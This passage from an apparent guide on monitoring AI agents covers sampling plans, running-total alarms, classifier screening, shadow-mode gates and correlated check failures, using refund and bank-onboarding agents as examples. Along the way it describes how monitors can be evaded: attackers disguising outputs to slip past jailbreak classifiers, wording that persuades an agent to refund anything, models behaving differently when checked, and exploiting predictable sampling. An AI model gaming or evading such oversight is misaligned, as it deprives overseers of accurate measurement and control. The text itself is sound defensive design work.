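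Hryniewicz considers the return to full checking after a single error the plan's weakest point. At an error rate of 1%, reviewers would find a wrong refund in the sample once every 2,000 refunds on average, so they would have to return to full checking about once a day even though the error rate hadn't changed. Dodge and a colleague, Torrey, published two less strict versions in 1951. In the first, the company keeps sampling after one error and returns to full checking only if it finds another within a set number of further checks. In the second, it also checks the next four items immediately after the first error, in case there has been a sudden rise in errors.

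Other plans have several levels of sampling. A company could start by checking one refund in four, then drop to one in 16 and later one in 64, moving down a level after each run of correct refunds and back up a level after an error. The EU rule that lets payment providers skip authentication while fraud stays low is similar, but it depends on measured fraud rates instead of single errors.

Australia uses Dodge's method at its border. In November 2016, the four-item version covered 21 categories of plant products, such as dried apricots, almonds and green coffee beans, according to Rossiter and Hester's *Designing Biosecurity Inspection Regimes to Account for Stakeholder Incentives*. The agriculture department applies such plans to goods it considers low-risk. The same restriction makes sense for AI systems, since any sampling plan will let some harmful actions through.

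Under such a plan, the company can estimate the error rate by dividing the number of wrong items by the number checked. Decrouez and Robinson show in *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans* that this estimate is biased if the company calculates it at the end of a cycle, when a check has just found an error. With i at 100 and a true rate of 0.1%, their formula puts the estimate about 8% too high after ten cycles. The company can avoid this bias by calculating the rate after a fixed number of checks, such as every 1,000.

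### What errors in the check do to the plan

The figures above assume a check that never makes mistakes. When the check misses an error, the wrong refund goes out and the plan also counts it as correct. The table shows the effect when 5% of refunds, or 100 a day, are wrong.

| Miss rate of the check | Chance that 100 refunds in a row look correct | Average share checked | Wrong refunds paid per day |
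|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 90% | 10 |
| 20% | 1.7% | 76% | 39 |
| 50% | 8.0% | 40% | 80 |

A miss rate of 20% almost quadruples the number of wrong refunds paid. If the same check ran on every refund all day, it would let through only 20 wrong refunds. The rest of the increase happens because the plan returns to sampling too soon.

False alarms have the opposite effect. If 0.1% of refunds are wrong but the check also flags 2% of the correct ones, the average share of refunds checked rises from 5.5% to about 30%. A person should therefore confirm each finding before it triggers full checking. The person can miss errors too, so the company should know the miss rate of the whole process before it relies on the plan's guarantee.

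### Why a burst can be over before the plan reacts

With f at 0.05, the sample includes one in 20 wrong refunds on average, so about 19 go out before the plan reacts, regardless of the error rate. If a faulty update causes 15 wrong refunds before someone fixes it, there is a 46% chance that the sample contains none of them.

The reviewer's delay makes this worse. Suppose a fraudster finds wording that persuades the agent to refund anything and sends 30 requests within a minute. The chance that at least one lands in the sample is 79%. But if the reviewer takes ten minutes to look at it, the agent has already paid the others, and the plan switches to full checking after the attack has ended. A fixed cap on the value of refunds per hour would have limited the loss whether or not any of these requests were sampled.

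Dodge considered sudden changes when choosing f. If the error rate jumps to p, the chance that sampling finds nothing wrong in the next N items is (1 − fp)^N. The company can set the largest such chance it will accept and solve for f. If it checks 5% of refunds (f = 0.05), it has a 90% chance of noticing a jump to a 5% error rate within about 920 refunds. To have the same chance within 200 refunds, it would have to check about 23% of them.

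It also helps to check earlier items after finding a defect. In one variant that Hryniewicz describes, the inspector checks one random item from each group and, if it is defective, checks the rest of the group. An AI system's logs make this easy. After one wrong refund, a program could pull up every recent refund that involved the same product, wording or customer account.

Dodge's limit of 1.5% also assumes that the error rate is steady. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan guarantees a different limit without this assumption. By the formula Hryniewicz gives, the limit in the refund example rises to 15.8%. The rate of uncaught errors would reach this limit if every refund were correct during full checking and wrong during sampling, as if someone were trying to outsmart the inspector.

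Critics call these conditions unrealistic, which is fair for a factory, where a machine's output doesn't depend on whether anyone inspects it. But a fraudster who notices that refunds no longer take ten minutes could come closer to these conditions, and so could a model that behaves differently when it detects a check, as some models do in tests. The company should therefore hide which phase the plan is in, for example by adding a similar delay to unchecked refunds.

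### Running totals for slow drift

Dodge's plan reacts to single errors, so it can't distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 2% except by returning to full checking more often. A running-total test is better for this. Statisticians call it CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each day, the company adds the number of errors it found to a total and subtracts a fixed allowance k. The total never goes below zero, and the company raises an alarm when it reaches a limit h:

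new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + errors found − k)

Suppose the company checks 100 random refunds a day and normally finds one wrong. It sets k at 2 and h at 5. Here is what might happen after the agent gets slightly worse:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

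No single day looks alarming, since three or four errors in a day can happen by chance. But the total reaches 5 on the eighth day and sets off the alarm.

A simpler rule would raise an alarm on any day with at least six errors. That rule and the running total each give a false alarm roughly once in five years, but the running total detects a small change much sooner.

| True error rate | Average time to alarm, six errors in a day | Average time to alarm, running total |
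|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | About 1,700 days | About 1,900 days |
| 2% | 60 days | 20 days |
| 3% | 12 days | 5 days |

Even in 20 days, the agent would pay about 800 wrong refunds. The company could shorten this period by checking more refunds, or by lowering h and accepting more false alarms.

Dodge's plan detects a sudden failure faster than a daily total does. If 30% of refunds went wrong, the sample would contain an error after 67 refunds on average, or about 50 minutes. Hryniewicz describes a plan by Bourke that combines the methods, using running totals to decide when to start and end full checking. In Bourke's examples, it switched to full checking much less often than Dodge's plan, with the same guaranteed limit on errors.

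### A cheap screen on everything

Screening, unlike sampling, gives every action some kind of check. If a screen costs 1% as much as the full reading of a coding session and sends 5% of sessions on for that reading, the monthly bill falls from €22,000 to about €1,300. The chance of catching a harmful session then depends on how good the screen is.

The best-documented example is a set of classifiers at Anthropic that detect and block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of what is harmful and what is acceptable. One classifier read the user's input and another read the model's output as it appeared. The system increased compute use by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

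*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute its classifiers need. The team first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the output together with the input, because attackers had learned to disguise answers so that they looked harmless on their own. The new classifier was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. The team then added a smaller model to screen exchanges first, and later replaced that model with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal activity the main model has already computed and so adds almost no compute.

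| System | Computing cost, compared with the earlier design | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reads input and output together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| A smaller model screens, and about 10% goes to the larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| A probe screens, and about 5.5% goes to the larger model | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

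If the earlier design in the table used as much computation as the one in the first paper, the final system adds 3.5% of 23%, or about 0.8%, to the computation required. This is consistent with the figure of about 1% that Srikumar and Nguyen report. Screening accounts for only part of the reduction, since a newer, more efficient version of the larger classifier had already cut the added computation to a third.

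The middle system screened everything with a small model, which cost about a third as much per use as the large model, and ran the large model on only a tenth. Together they cost about 43% as much as running the large model on everything, and the screen accounted for 77% of that. Even if the large model had been free, the total would have fallen by less than a quarter, so the next big saving had to come from a cheaper screen.

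Refusals fell from 0.38% of exchanges in the first paper to 0.05% in the final system, or from 3,800 to 500 per million. Most of that drop came before the screen was added, since a later version of the two-classifier design already refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the single classifier did without a screen. These figures include any justified refusals, so the false alarm rate is slightly lower. The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial in which the system ran alongside real traffic.

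The security results are encouraging but imprecise. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts. Nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. But with only one finding, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 28 per million attempts, so the test can't establish that the final system is safer than the earlier ones.

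Anthropic's system is also a gate. The probe scores the answer as the model writes it, and if the combined score of the probe and the larger classifier is too high, the system blocks the rest. The probe checks every exchange, but about 94.5% of them never wait for the larger classifier. Screening determines which check an action gets, but the company still has to decide whether the action waits for the result.

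The second check removes most false alarms but adds misses of its own, as in Claude Code's two-stage gate. If the screen misses 5% of harmful actions and the second check misses 10% of those it receives, together they miss 14.5%. The screen should therefore err toward flagging. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their small model so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks.

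An action that the screen wrongly passes never reaches the expensive check, so the company doesn't see the screen's misses. To measure them, it needs to send a small random share of the passed actions to the expensive check as well and count how many turn out to be harmful.

### Which cases to escalate

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* that the obvious rule of escalating the cases where the screen is least sure wastes expert checks and can make results worse. In their experiments, a probe flags high-stakes conversations and a larger model serves as the expert.

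In one case, the probe correctly rated a medical assistant's conversation about a wrist scan as low-stakes, but its confidence was low enough that the usual rule would have escalated the conversation. The expert would then have replaced the correct rating with a wrong one. In another case, a user asked a chatbot how to damage someone's car. The probe wrongly rated this as low-stakes with high confidence, so the usual rule would not have escalated it, although the expert would have corrected the rating.

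Pona and colleagues instead estimate how much the expert would improve the answer. For past cases with known answers, they subtract the probe's probability for the right answer from the expert's. They then train a second probe to predict this difference for new cases, and escalate only the cases where the predicted difference exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a separate set of cases so that, with 90% confidence, the average share escalated stays within a budget.

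With a strong expert and a budget of 35% of cases, this method raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the older method of escalating the most uncertain cases. It also stopped escalating when further expert calls no longer helped, while the older method always used its whole budget. When the expert was worse than the probe on average, the new method could still find some cases where the expert's answer was better.

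The budget guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A wave of attacks or a new type of customer could break it, and even in normal conditions it limits only the average number of cases, so a busy hour could exceed the budget. Half the test conversations were high-stakes, a far larger share than most companies would see. But the idea also applies to human reviewers. If a reviewer is likely to approve an action that the screen has rightly flagged, passing it on takes time and makes the outcome worse.

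A checker can also be confident about a kind of case that nobody has audited. In *The Alignment Flywheel*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose a design that gives each candidate action a safety score and separately measures the checker's uncertainty about that score and how poorly past audits cover similar cases. If either measure is too high, the system sends the case for verification instead of carrying out the action.

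Their example is a hospital assistant that drafts a reply to a patient who reports a possible side effect and asks whether to keep taking a new medicine. Even if the reply has a good safety score, the system holds it because the hospital has verified few replies of this kind. For refunds, a company could simply count the audited cases in each category. If it has audited only 12 refunds for a new product and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 22%.

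This rule directs checks to where the company knows least, which a screen trained on past cases can't do by itself. The hard part is deciding which cases count as similar. If the hospital treats all questions about medicines as one category, thousands of audited replies about opening hours for prescriptions could hide the fact that no replies about side effects have been audited. Malomgré and Simoens show that their design can run, but they don't yet have evidence that it works in all the uses they propose.

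### When random checks deter

Random checks can also deter people who know about them and care about the penalty, as in the earlier example of false invoices. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector decides how often to check and the other side decides how hard to try to comply. In Rossiter and Hester's version, a border regulator announces its inspection rule first, and an importer then decides how much to spend on keeping pests and soil out of its goods. For a single shipment, the importer's expected cost is roughly:

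spending on cleaning + chance of inspection × (cost of an inspection + chance of contamination × cost of treatment)

Cleaning reduces only the last part, the chance of contamination times the cost of treatment. If treatment is cheap, the importer has little reason to clean, even if inspections are expensive, because it pays for inspections whether or not its goods are clean.

Under Dodge's plan, the cost of inspection is also an incentive to prevent errors, because a failed inspection leads to many more inspections. Suppose an outside firm runs the refund agent and must pay €2 for every refund the company checks. When the company finds an error in its sample, it checks all of the next 100 refunds instead of about five, which costs the firm at least €190 more. One error in 20 lands in the sample, so each error costs the firm about €9.50 on average. The firm saves money if it can prevent an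 error for less than that.

Rossiter and Hester conclude that such plans suit goods where being inspected or failing an inspection is expensive and importers can buy a cost-effective fix. An importer with no affordable way to improve has little reason to change, even if the penalty is high.

In a field trial in Australia, Rossiter, Mody and colleagues tested rules of this kind on importers of peat and vegetable seeds (*Testing incentive-based drivers for importer compliance*, 2019 report). They found little evidence that importers changed their behaviour. The savings from fewer inspections were fairly small, and the department had trouble communicating the rules. In theory, both problems would weaken deterrence, but we can't tell from the trial which of them mattered.

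An AI model doesn't pay for extra checks or lose business when someone finds an error in its work. The developer can use the finding to retrain it, but this corrects the model afterwards rather than deterring it, and may work even if the model is unaware of any penalty. Telling the agent that the company checks 5% of its actions might change its behavior, but the company shouldn't rely on this without testing it. Checks could more plausibly deter the people around the agent, such as the vendor that runs it, suppliers who send it invoices and customers who try to trick it.

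### Drawing the sample

If the company checks every 20th refund, a fraudster who works out the pattern can safely send 19 false claims between checks. Choosing one refund at random from each group of 20 is better, but if the check falls on the third refund in a group, anyone who notices it knows that the next 17 won't be checked. When people may be watching for checks, the company should decide at random, and separately for each refund, whether to check it.

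The software should draw the random number only after the agent has committed to an action, and in a place the agent can't read. Otherwise, an agent or attacker that learns which actions the company will check could behave well only on those, and the sample would make the system look safer than it is.

The sample should also favor cases where more is at stake. Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 daily refunds are for €20 and 100 are for €400, and the company can check 100 refunds a day. The checks cover 5% of the money on average if every refund is equally likely to be checked, but about 28% if the likelihood is proportional to the amount.

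| | Chance of a check, equal | Chance of a check, by amount | Checks per day, by amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 refund | 5% | 2.6% | 49 |
| €400 refund | 5% | 51% | 51 |

The company has to correct for the weighting when it estimates how often the agent errs. An error found in a €20 refund represents about 39 such errors, while one found in a €400 refund represents about two. Dividing the errors found by the 100 checks would give too much weight to the large refunds.

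Even the least important refunds should have some chance of being checked. If the company never checked those below €20, it couldn't estimate their error rate, and a fraudster who discovered the threshold could send hundreds of claims for €19.

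## Combining the regimes, testing them and changing them

Most deployments need several regimes at once, because one agent can take actions with very different risks. Srikumar and Nguyen use the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, pull their credit histories and flag compliance risks. Suppose such an agent handles 1,000 applications a day for basic accounts without an overdraft.

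Before choosing the checks, the bank bars the agent from changing its own permissions or reporting suspicions to the authorities. Hsu and colleagues also forbid such reports in their example of an agent that reviews financial-crime alerts. The bank then makes account opening easier to undo by letting a new account receive money but not send it for the first 24 hours.

| What the agent does | How the bank checks it | Why |
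|---|---|---|
| Fetches identity, credit and company records | Gate by fixed rule: the request must match an open application | Nobody can undo a look at the wrong person's file, and software can check the match at once |
| Emails the applicant for a missing document | Gate by fixed rule on the template and address; people review a random 2% afterwards | The bank can't recall an email, but judging whether the request was necessary takes a person |
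| Writes case notes | A model compares a random 5% with the documents | Errors are easy to correct |
| Rates the applicant's risk | A model repeats every rating in parallel, and a program compares groups of applicants each week | A wrong rating does little harm until an account can send money, and unfairness may show only across many cases |
| Opens a standard account | Gate by fixed rule; a random 5% also wait for a person; monitoring covers the first 24 hours | The requirements are mostly fixed, and the bank has a day to close a bad account |
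| Opens an account for a high-risk client, or after a possible match with a sanctions list | Waits for a person | The harm could be serious, and the decision takes judgement |
| Refuses an application | Waits for a person | The applicant bears the harm, and Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated refusals |

Suppose 800 applications a day meet the fixed requirements for a standard account and the other 200 go to a person. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a similar split in a real deployment, where an agent checked applicants for a consumer credit product and about four in five cases went through the same day without human involvement. With the 40 random holds, the bank's staff have 240 cases a day. At 15 minutes each, that is 60 hours of work, not counting spare capacity for busy periods.

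The assignment would need another legal check in each country. According to *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy requires human participation or oversight when AI is used to approve account openings. A bank there would have to find out whether reviewing 5% of standard accounts meets that requirement.

### Why a gate needs a sample behind it

The gate's log shows which applications it stopped, but it doesn't distinguish bad applications that passed from good ones. The random 5% sample is the bank's only systematic way to find those misses. Complaints and fraud losses reveal some of them, but only later and only if someone notices.

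Suppose reviewers examine 800 of these held applications over 20 working days and find four that the gate should have stopped. That is 0.5%, or about four bad applications a day among the 800 that pass each day. If the gate also stops 12 bad applications a day, it misses about four in 16, or 25%. With only four findings, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 8% to 46%, and it would be higher if the reviewers also missed some.

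The sample stops only one in 20 of the bad accounts, so the gated class needs monitoring as well. For example, 15 people might apply from the same phone, each with documents that satisfy the rules. A monitor that compares accounts could find the connection within the 24 hours before any money can leave.

Both the monitor and the sample should start from the accounts in the bank's main system, because the gate's log leaves out any account that bypassed the gate. Guda and colleagues consider such bypasses the main way their own controls could fail in practice.

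Even this sample excludes people who never reach a decision. In the deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, about one in nine applicants had only one working contact channel, so they couldn't complete the two-step login and never entered the automated process. The bank should also count how many applicants drop out at each step.

### Introducing a gate in shadow mode

In shadow mode, a gate judges live actions and records what it would have done, but blocks nothing. The bank keeps its existing approval process in the meantime, so it can measure false alarms before they affect applicants. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that caught most attacks in recorded runs but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs. At that rate, the bank's gate would stop more than 230 good applications a day.

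The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the conditions for enforcement before anyone looks at the results. The bank might require a false alarm rate of at most 1% and no recurring type of false alarm.
2. Run the gate on every live application for ten working days.
3. Have people judge every application it flags and a random sample of those it passes, without showing them its verdict.
4. Fix the causes of false alarms, then measure again on new applications.
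5. Turn on blocking, submit a test application that breaks a rule, and confirm that no account opens.
6. Enforce on a small share of applications first, and keep a single setting that returns the gate to shadow mode.

The third step is necessary because a disagreement with the existing process isn't always a false alarm. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) makes this point about comparing a shadow policy with an active one, and says that measuring error rates requires cases with known or independently judged answers. Suppose the gate flags 240 of 8,000 applications that the existing process approved, and human reviewers find that 40 were bad. The other 200 are false alarms, a rate of about 2.5%. If 150 of those came from names spelled differently on two documents, a better matching rule could cut the rate to about 0.6%.

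Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, followed a similar procedure with a monitor that checks an AI system's daily output for errors disguised as plausible text. On its first live run in shadow mode, the monitor wrongly flagged repeated star ratings as filler, which it would have done every day. Wu fixed this, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without flagging anything. Before turning it on fully, Wu found that the program never loaded the file containing the on switch, so it would have stayed in shadow mode. Wu missed another fault, and on the first day of full operation, reports were labeled as if the monitor's findings affected quality scores, although the scores hadn't changed.

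The monitor flagged nothing over the next 12 recorded days. Wu had committed in advance not to present a period without flags as success, so Wu gives no figure for the monitor's accuracy in live use. Similarly, if the bank's gate flags nothing in shadow mode, the bank learns that false alarms are rare, but not whether the gate would stop a bad application.

Shadow mode also can't show how anyone reacts to being blocked. The agent might try another route, and a fraudster might change the documents and apply again, so the bank should watch repeat attempts closely in the first weeks of enforcement.

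### Conditions for loosening and tightening

Dodge's rule from the previous section switches automatically between sampling and full checking. People have to decide on other changes, and the bank should write down the conditions for making them before anyone wants a particular answer. The numbers here are examples.

| Change | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hold 1% of standard accounts instead of 5% | Fewer than one approved account in 1,000 is bad | 3,000 clean reviews in a row since the last reset |
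| Let the gate open a type of account that people now approve | The law allows it, and the gate misses no more than the reviewers do | Shadow results for that type, and test cases given to both |
| Hold all accounts that resemble recent bad ones, and lock payments from other new accounts for three days | Reviewers find two bad accounts in the sample in one week | The two confirmed findings |
| Stop the agent | An account has no matching record in the gate's log | One confirmed case |

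Loosening the checks needs much more evidence than tightening them, because a needless week of extra checks usually does less harm than a month of bad accounts. At 40 reviews a day, collecting 3,000 clean ones takes 75 working days, whereas two findings in a week are enough to tighten. If one account in 1,000 is bad, two or more findings happen by chance in a week about once a year. If the rate rises to one in 100, the chance of this in the first week is 59%.

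The bank must also be able to carry out the stricter regime. Sending all 1,000 applications to people would take 250 hours a day, so a rule requiring a return to full human review would fail when the bank needed it. Holding similar cases and extending the payment lock is more realistic.

### What resets the evidence

A clean record is evidence about the system that produced it. The count should return to zero, and the hold to 5%, after any of these events:

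- a new model version, in the agent or in a check
- a new tool or a wider permission
- a new type of client
- the removal or weakening of a control
- a change in the bank's own policy
- an incident.

Hsu and colleagues list similar changes that cancel an agent's approval and distinguish them from changes that need only partial retesting, but they don't say exactly where the line falls. There is little research to draw on. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers relevant to validating AI agents and found only 14 mainly concerned with whether a system stays valid over time.

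A provider can switch the bank to a new model version without the bank choosing it. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested AI models as judges of agents' actions. One provider served a different version from the one Yang expected in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign of the change was the model name recorded with each call. The bank should record that name with every call and have a program raise an alert when it changes.

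Frequent resets make loosening difficult. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, an approval lasts one month at most. In a month the bank would collect about 800 reviews, and even if all were clean, it could conclude only that fewer than about one account in 270 is bad. If the vendor replaces the model every month, the bank will never reach 3,000 at this rate. It can review more cases or ask the vendor to keep the version fixed, but it may have to keep the 5% hold.

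Replaying old cases provides some evidence sooner. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) proposes running stored cases through both the old and new rules before making a change, and listing those the new rules would newly allow, refuse or send to a person. The newly allowed cases deserve the closest reading. The bank could do the same with a new model, though old cases are weak evidence about new kinds of fraud.

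A policy change can cause errors before it reaches the agent. In Guda and colleagues' deployment, the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. The new policy document was still awaiting sign-off, so the agent kept demanding the check. Internal audit found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. Guda and colleagues suggest sending affected cases to a person from when a newer policy arrives until someone approves it.

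### Testing the checks

The quickest way to measure a miss rate is to plant cases with known answers. The bank could submit 100 bad applications, including forged documents, misspelled names from a sanctions list and companies whose ownership looks suspicious only when someone compares three documents. If the gate stops 90, its miss rate on such cases is about 10%, plausibly between 5% and 18%. Software must intercept any planted applications that pass, so that no account opens, and label all 100 to keep them from distorting the bank's statistics. In Wu's system, automated tests added invented failures to the real records about three times a day for roughly two months.

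A good score can mislead if the people who built the gate also wrote the planted cases. Wu's fixed rules caught all six known patterns they were designed for, but none of four new ones. Someone else should therefore write at least some of the cases.

Wu also turned off the rules one at a time and confirmed that the case each was meant to catch then got through. If the case is still flagged, another rule is catching it. Wu had reason to be this thorough, because the system had once run 67 checks for months on nothing but empty text.

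Human reviewers need the same kind of test. Hsu and colleagues suggest adding harmless but clearly wrong proposals to their queue and stopping any they approve from taking effect. They would also look at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If reviewers approve almost everything by reflex, the bank should treat the agent as working without approval. Hsu and colleagues want safeguards against using such tests to punish staff, and they don't yet know whether the results predict how reviewers handle unusual real cases.

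**Deliberate outages** show whether the gate fails closed. At a quiet hour, engineers can switch off the checker, then switch off the log storage, then slow the checker until it times out. No account should open during these tests, and every attempt should leave a record. The engineers should also watch what happens when the service returns, because hundreds of waiting applications may reach the reviewers at once.

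A response drill starts with a planted alert and ends when someone blocks the account. If nobody opens a Friday evening alert until Monday, the 24-hour payment lock will have expired, so the bank needs either weekend cover or a longer lock.

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes useful measures for a gate between an agent and its tools:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Delay added by the gate, at the 95th percentile | At most 5% of the median time a tool takes |
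| Share of actions with a record, including during restarts and outages | 100% |
| Median time a person takes to confirm an action | None given |
| Share of confirmation requests that people abandon | None given |

These are plans for a system still being built, and Racioppi reports no results. The 95th percentile is the delay that 95 in 100 checks stay within. If a tool typically takes 400 milliseconds, the target is 20 milliseconds. If the delays are independent, an application that needs 20 tool calls would still have a 64% chance of at least one check taking longer than 20 milliseconds.

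### Checks that fail together

Adding another check helps only if it catches what the others miss. As noted in the section on costs, if two checks each miss 20%, together they miss 4% when their errors are independent, but 20% when they miss the same cases. Out of 1,000 bad applications, 40 would get through in the first case and 200 in the second.

Most pairs are somewhere in between. Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, φ, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. For two checks that each miss 20%, the share that gets past both is:

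0.04 + 0.16φ

Yang measured φ on 560 agent actions that a gate should have blocked. When referrals to a person counted as misses, the median φ was 0.43 for two AI judges and 0.014 for fixed rules paired with a judge. If the same correlations applied to the bank's checks, about 11% of bad applications would get past two judges, and about 4% past the rules and a judge.

The measured rates show the same difference. Counting referrals as catches, two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed the same 5.2%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1%. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges. However, the developers had used some of these cases to write the rules, and the rules missed more than half of the cases in an outside set. Nobody was trying to evade the checks, so the result doesn't guarantee protection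 against an attacker.

Using many models doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) finds that ten AI judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. Buying from two vendors may therefore help less than the bank expects.

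Improving one check can also leave the combined result unchanged. Yang added rules for cloud software that cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. The bank should run its planted cases through each check separately, count the cases that every check misses, and choose the next check to catch those.

It also has to decide how to count referrals. In Yang's study, counting referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five conclusions. If the gate sends 100 bad applications to reviewers who miss 24% of them, only 76 are stopped.

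Different checks can fail together if they rely on the same data. If the gate, the monitor and the reviewers all use the same outdated policy, they may all approve the same mistake. If they all depend on the agent's own log, none of them can detect an action missing from it. At least one check should therefore use a separate source, such as the bank's account records or the policy document held by the compliance team.

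### What an outside assessor should ask to see

- **The agent's actions, the regime for each and its current permissions.** It is a bad sign if the agent's login allows something that isn't on the list.
- **The conditions for the last change of regime, with their date.** Conditions written after the results came in may have been chosen to fit them.
- **Reviews of a random sample of actions that passed the gate.** If the bank can show only what the gate stopped, it doesn't know the miss rate.
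- **Results on planted cases, for each check alone and for all of them together.** A perfect score means little if the gate's developers wrote every case.
- **The reviewers' approval times and rejection rates.** Approvals that take a few seconds however complicated the case is suggest that nobody is reading them.
- **The model version behind each decision.** The bank may know only which version it asked for.
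- **The record of the last deliberate outage.** Accounts that opened while the checker was off show that the gate fails open.
- **The timing of the last response drill.** The result is too favourable if the clock started when someone opened the alert, or if every drill took place during office hours.
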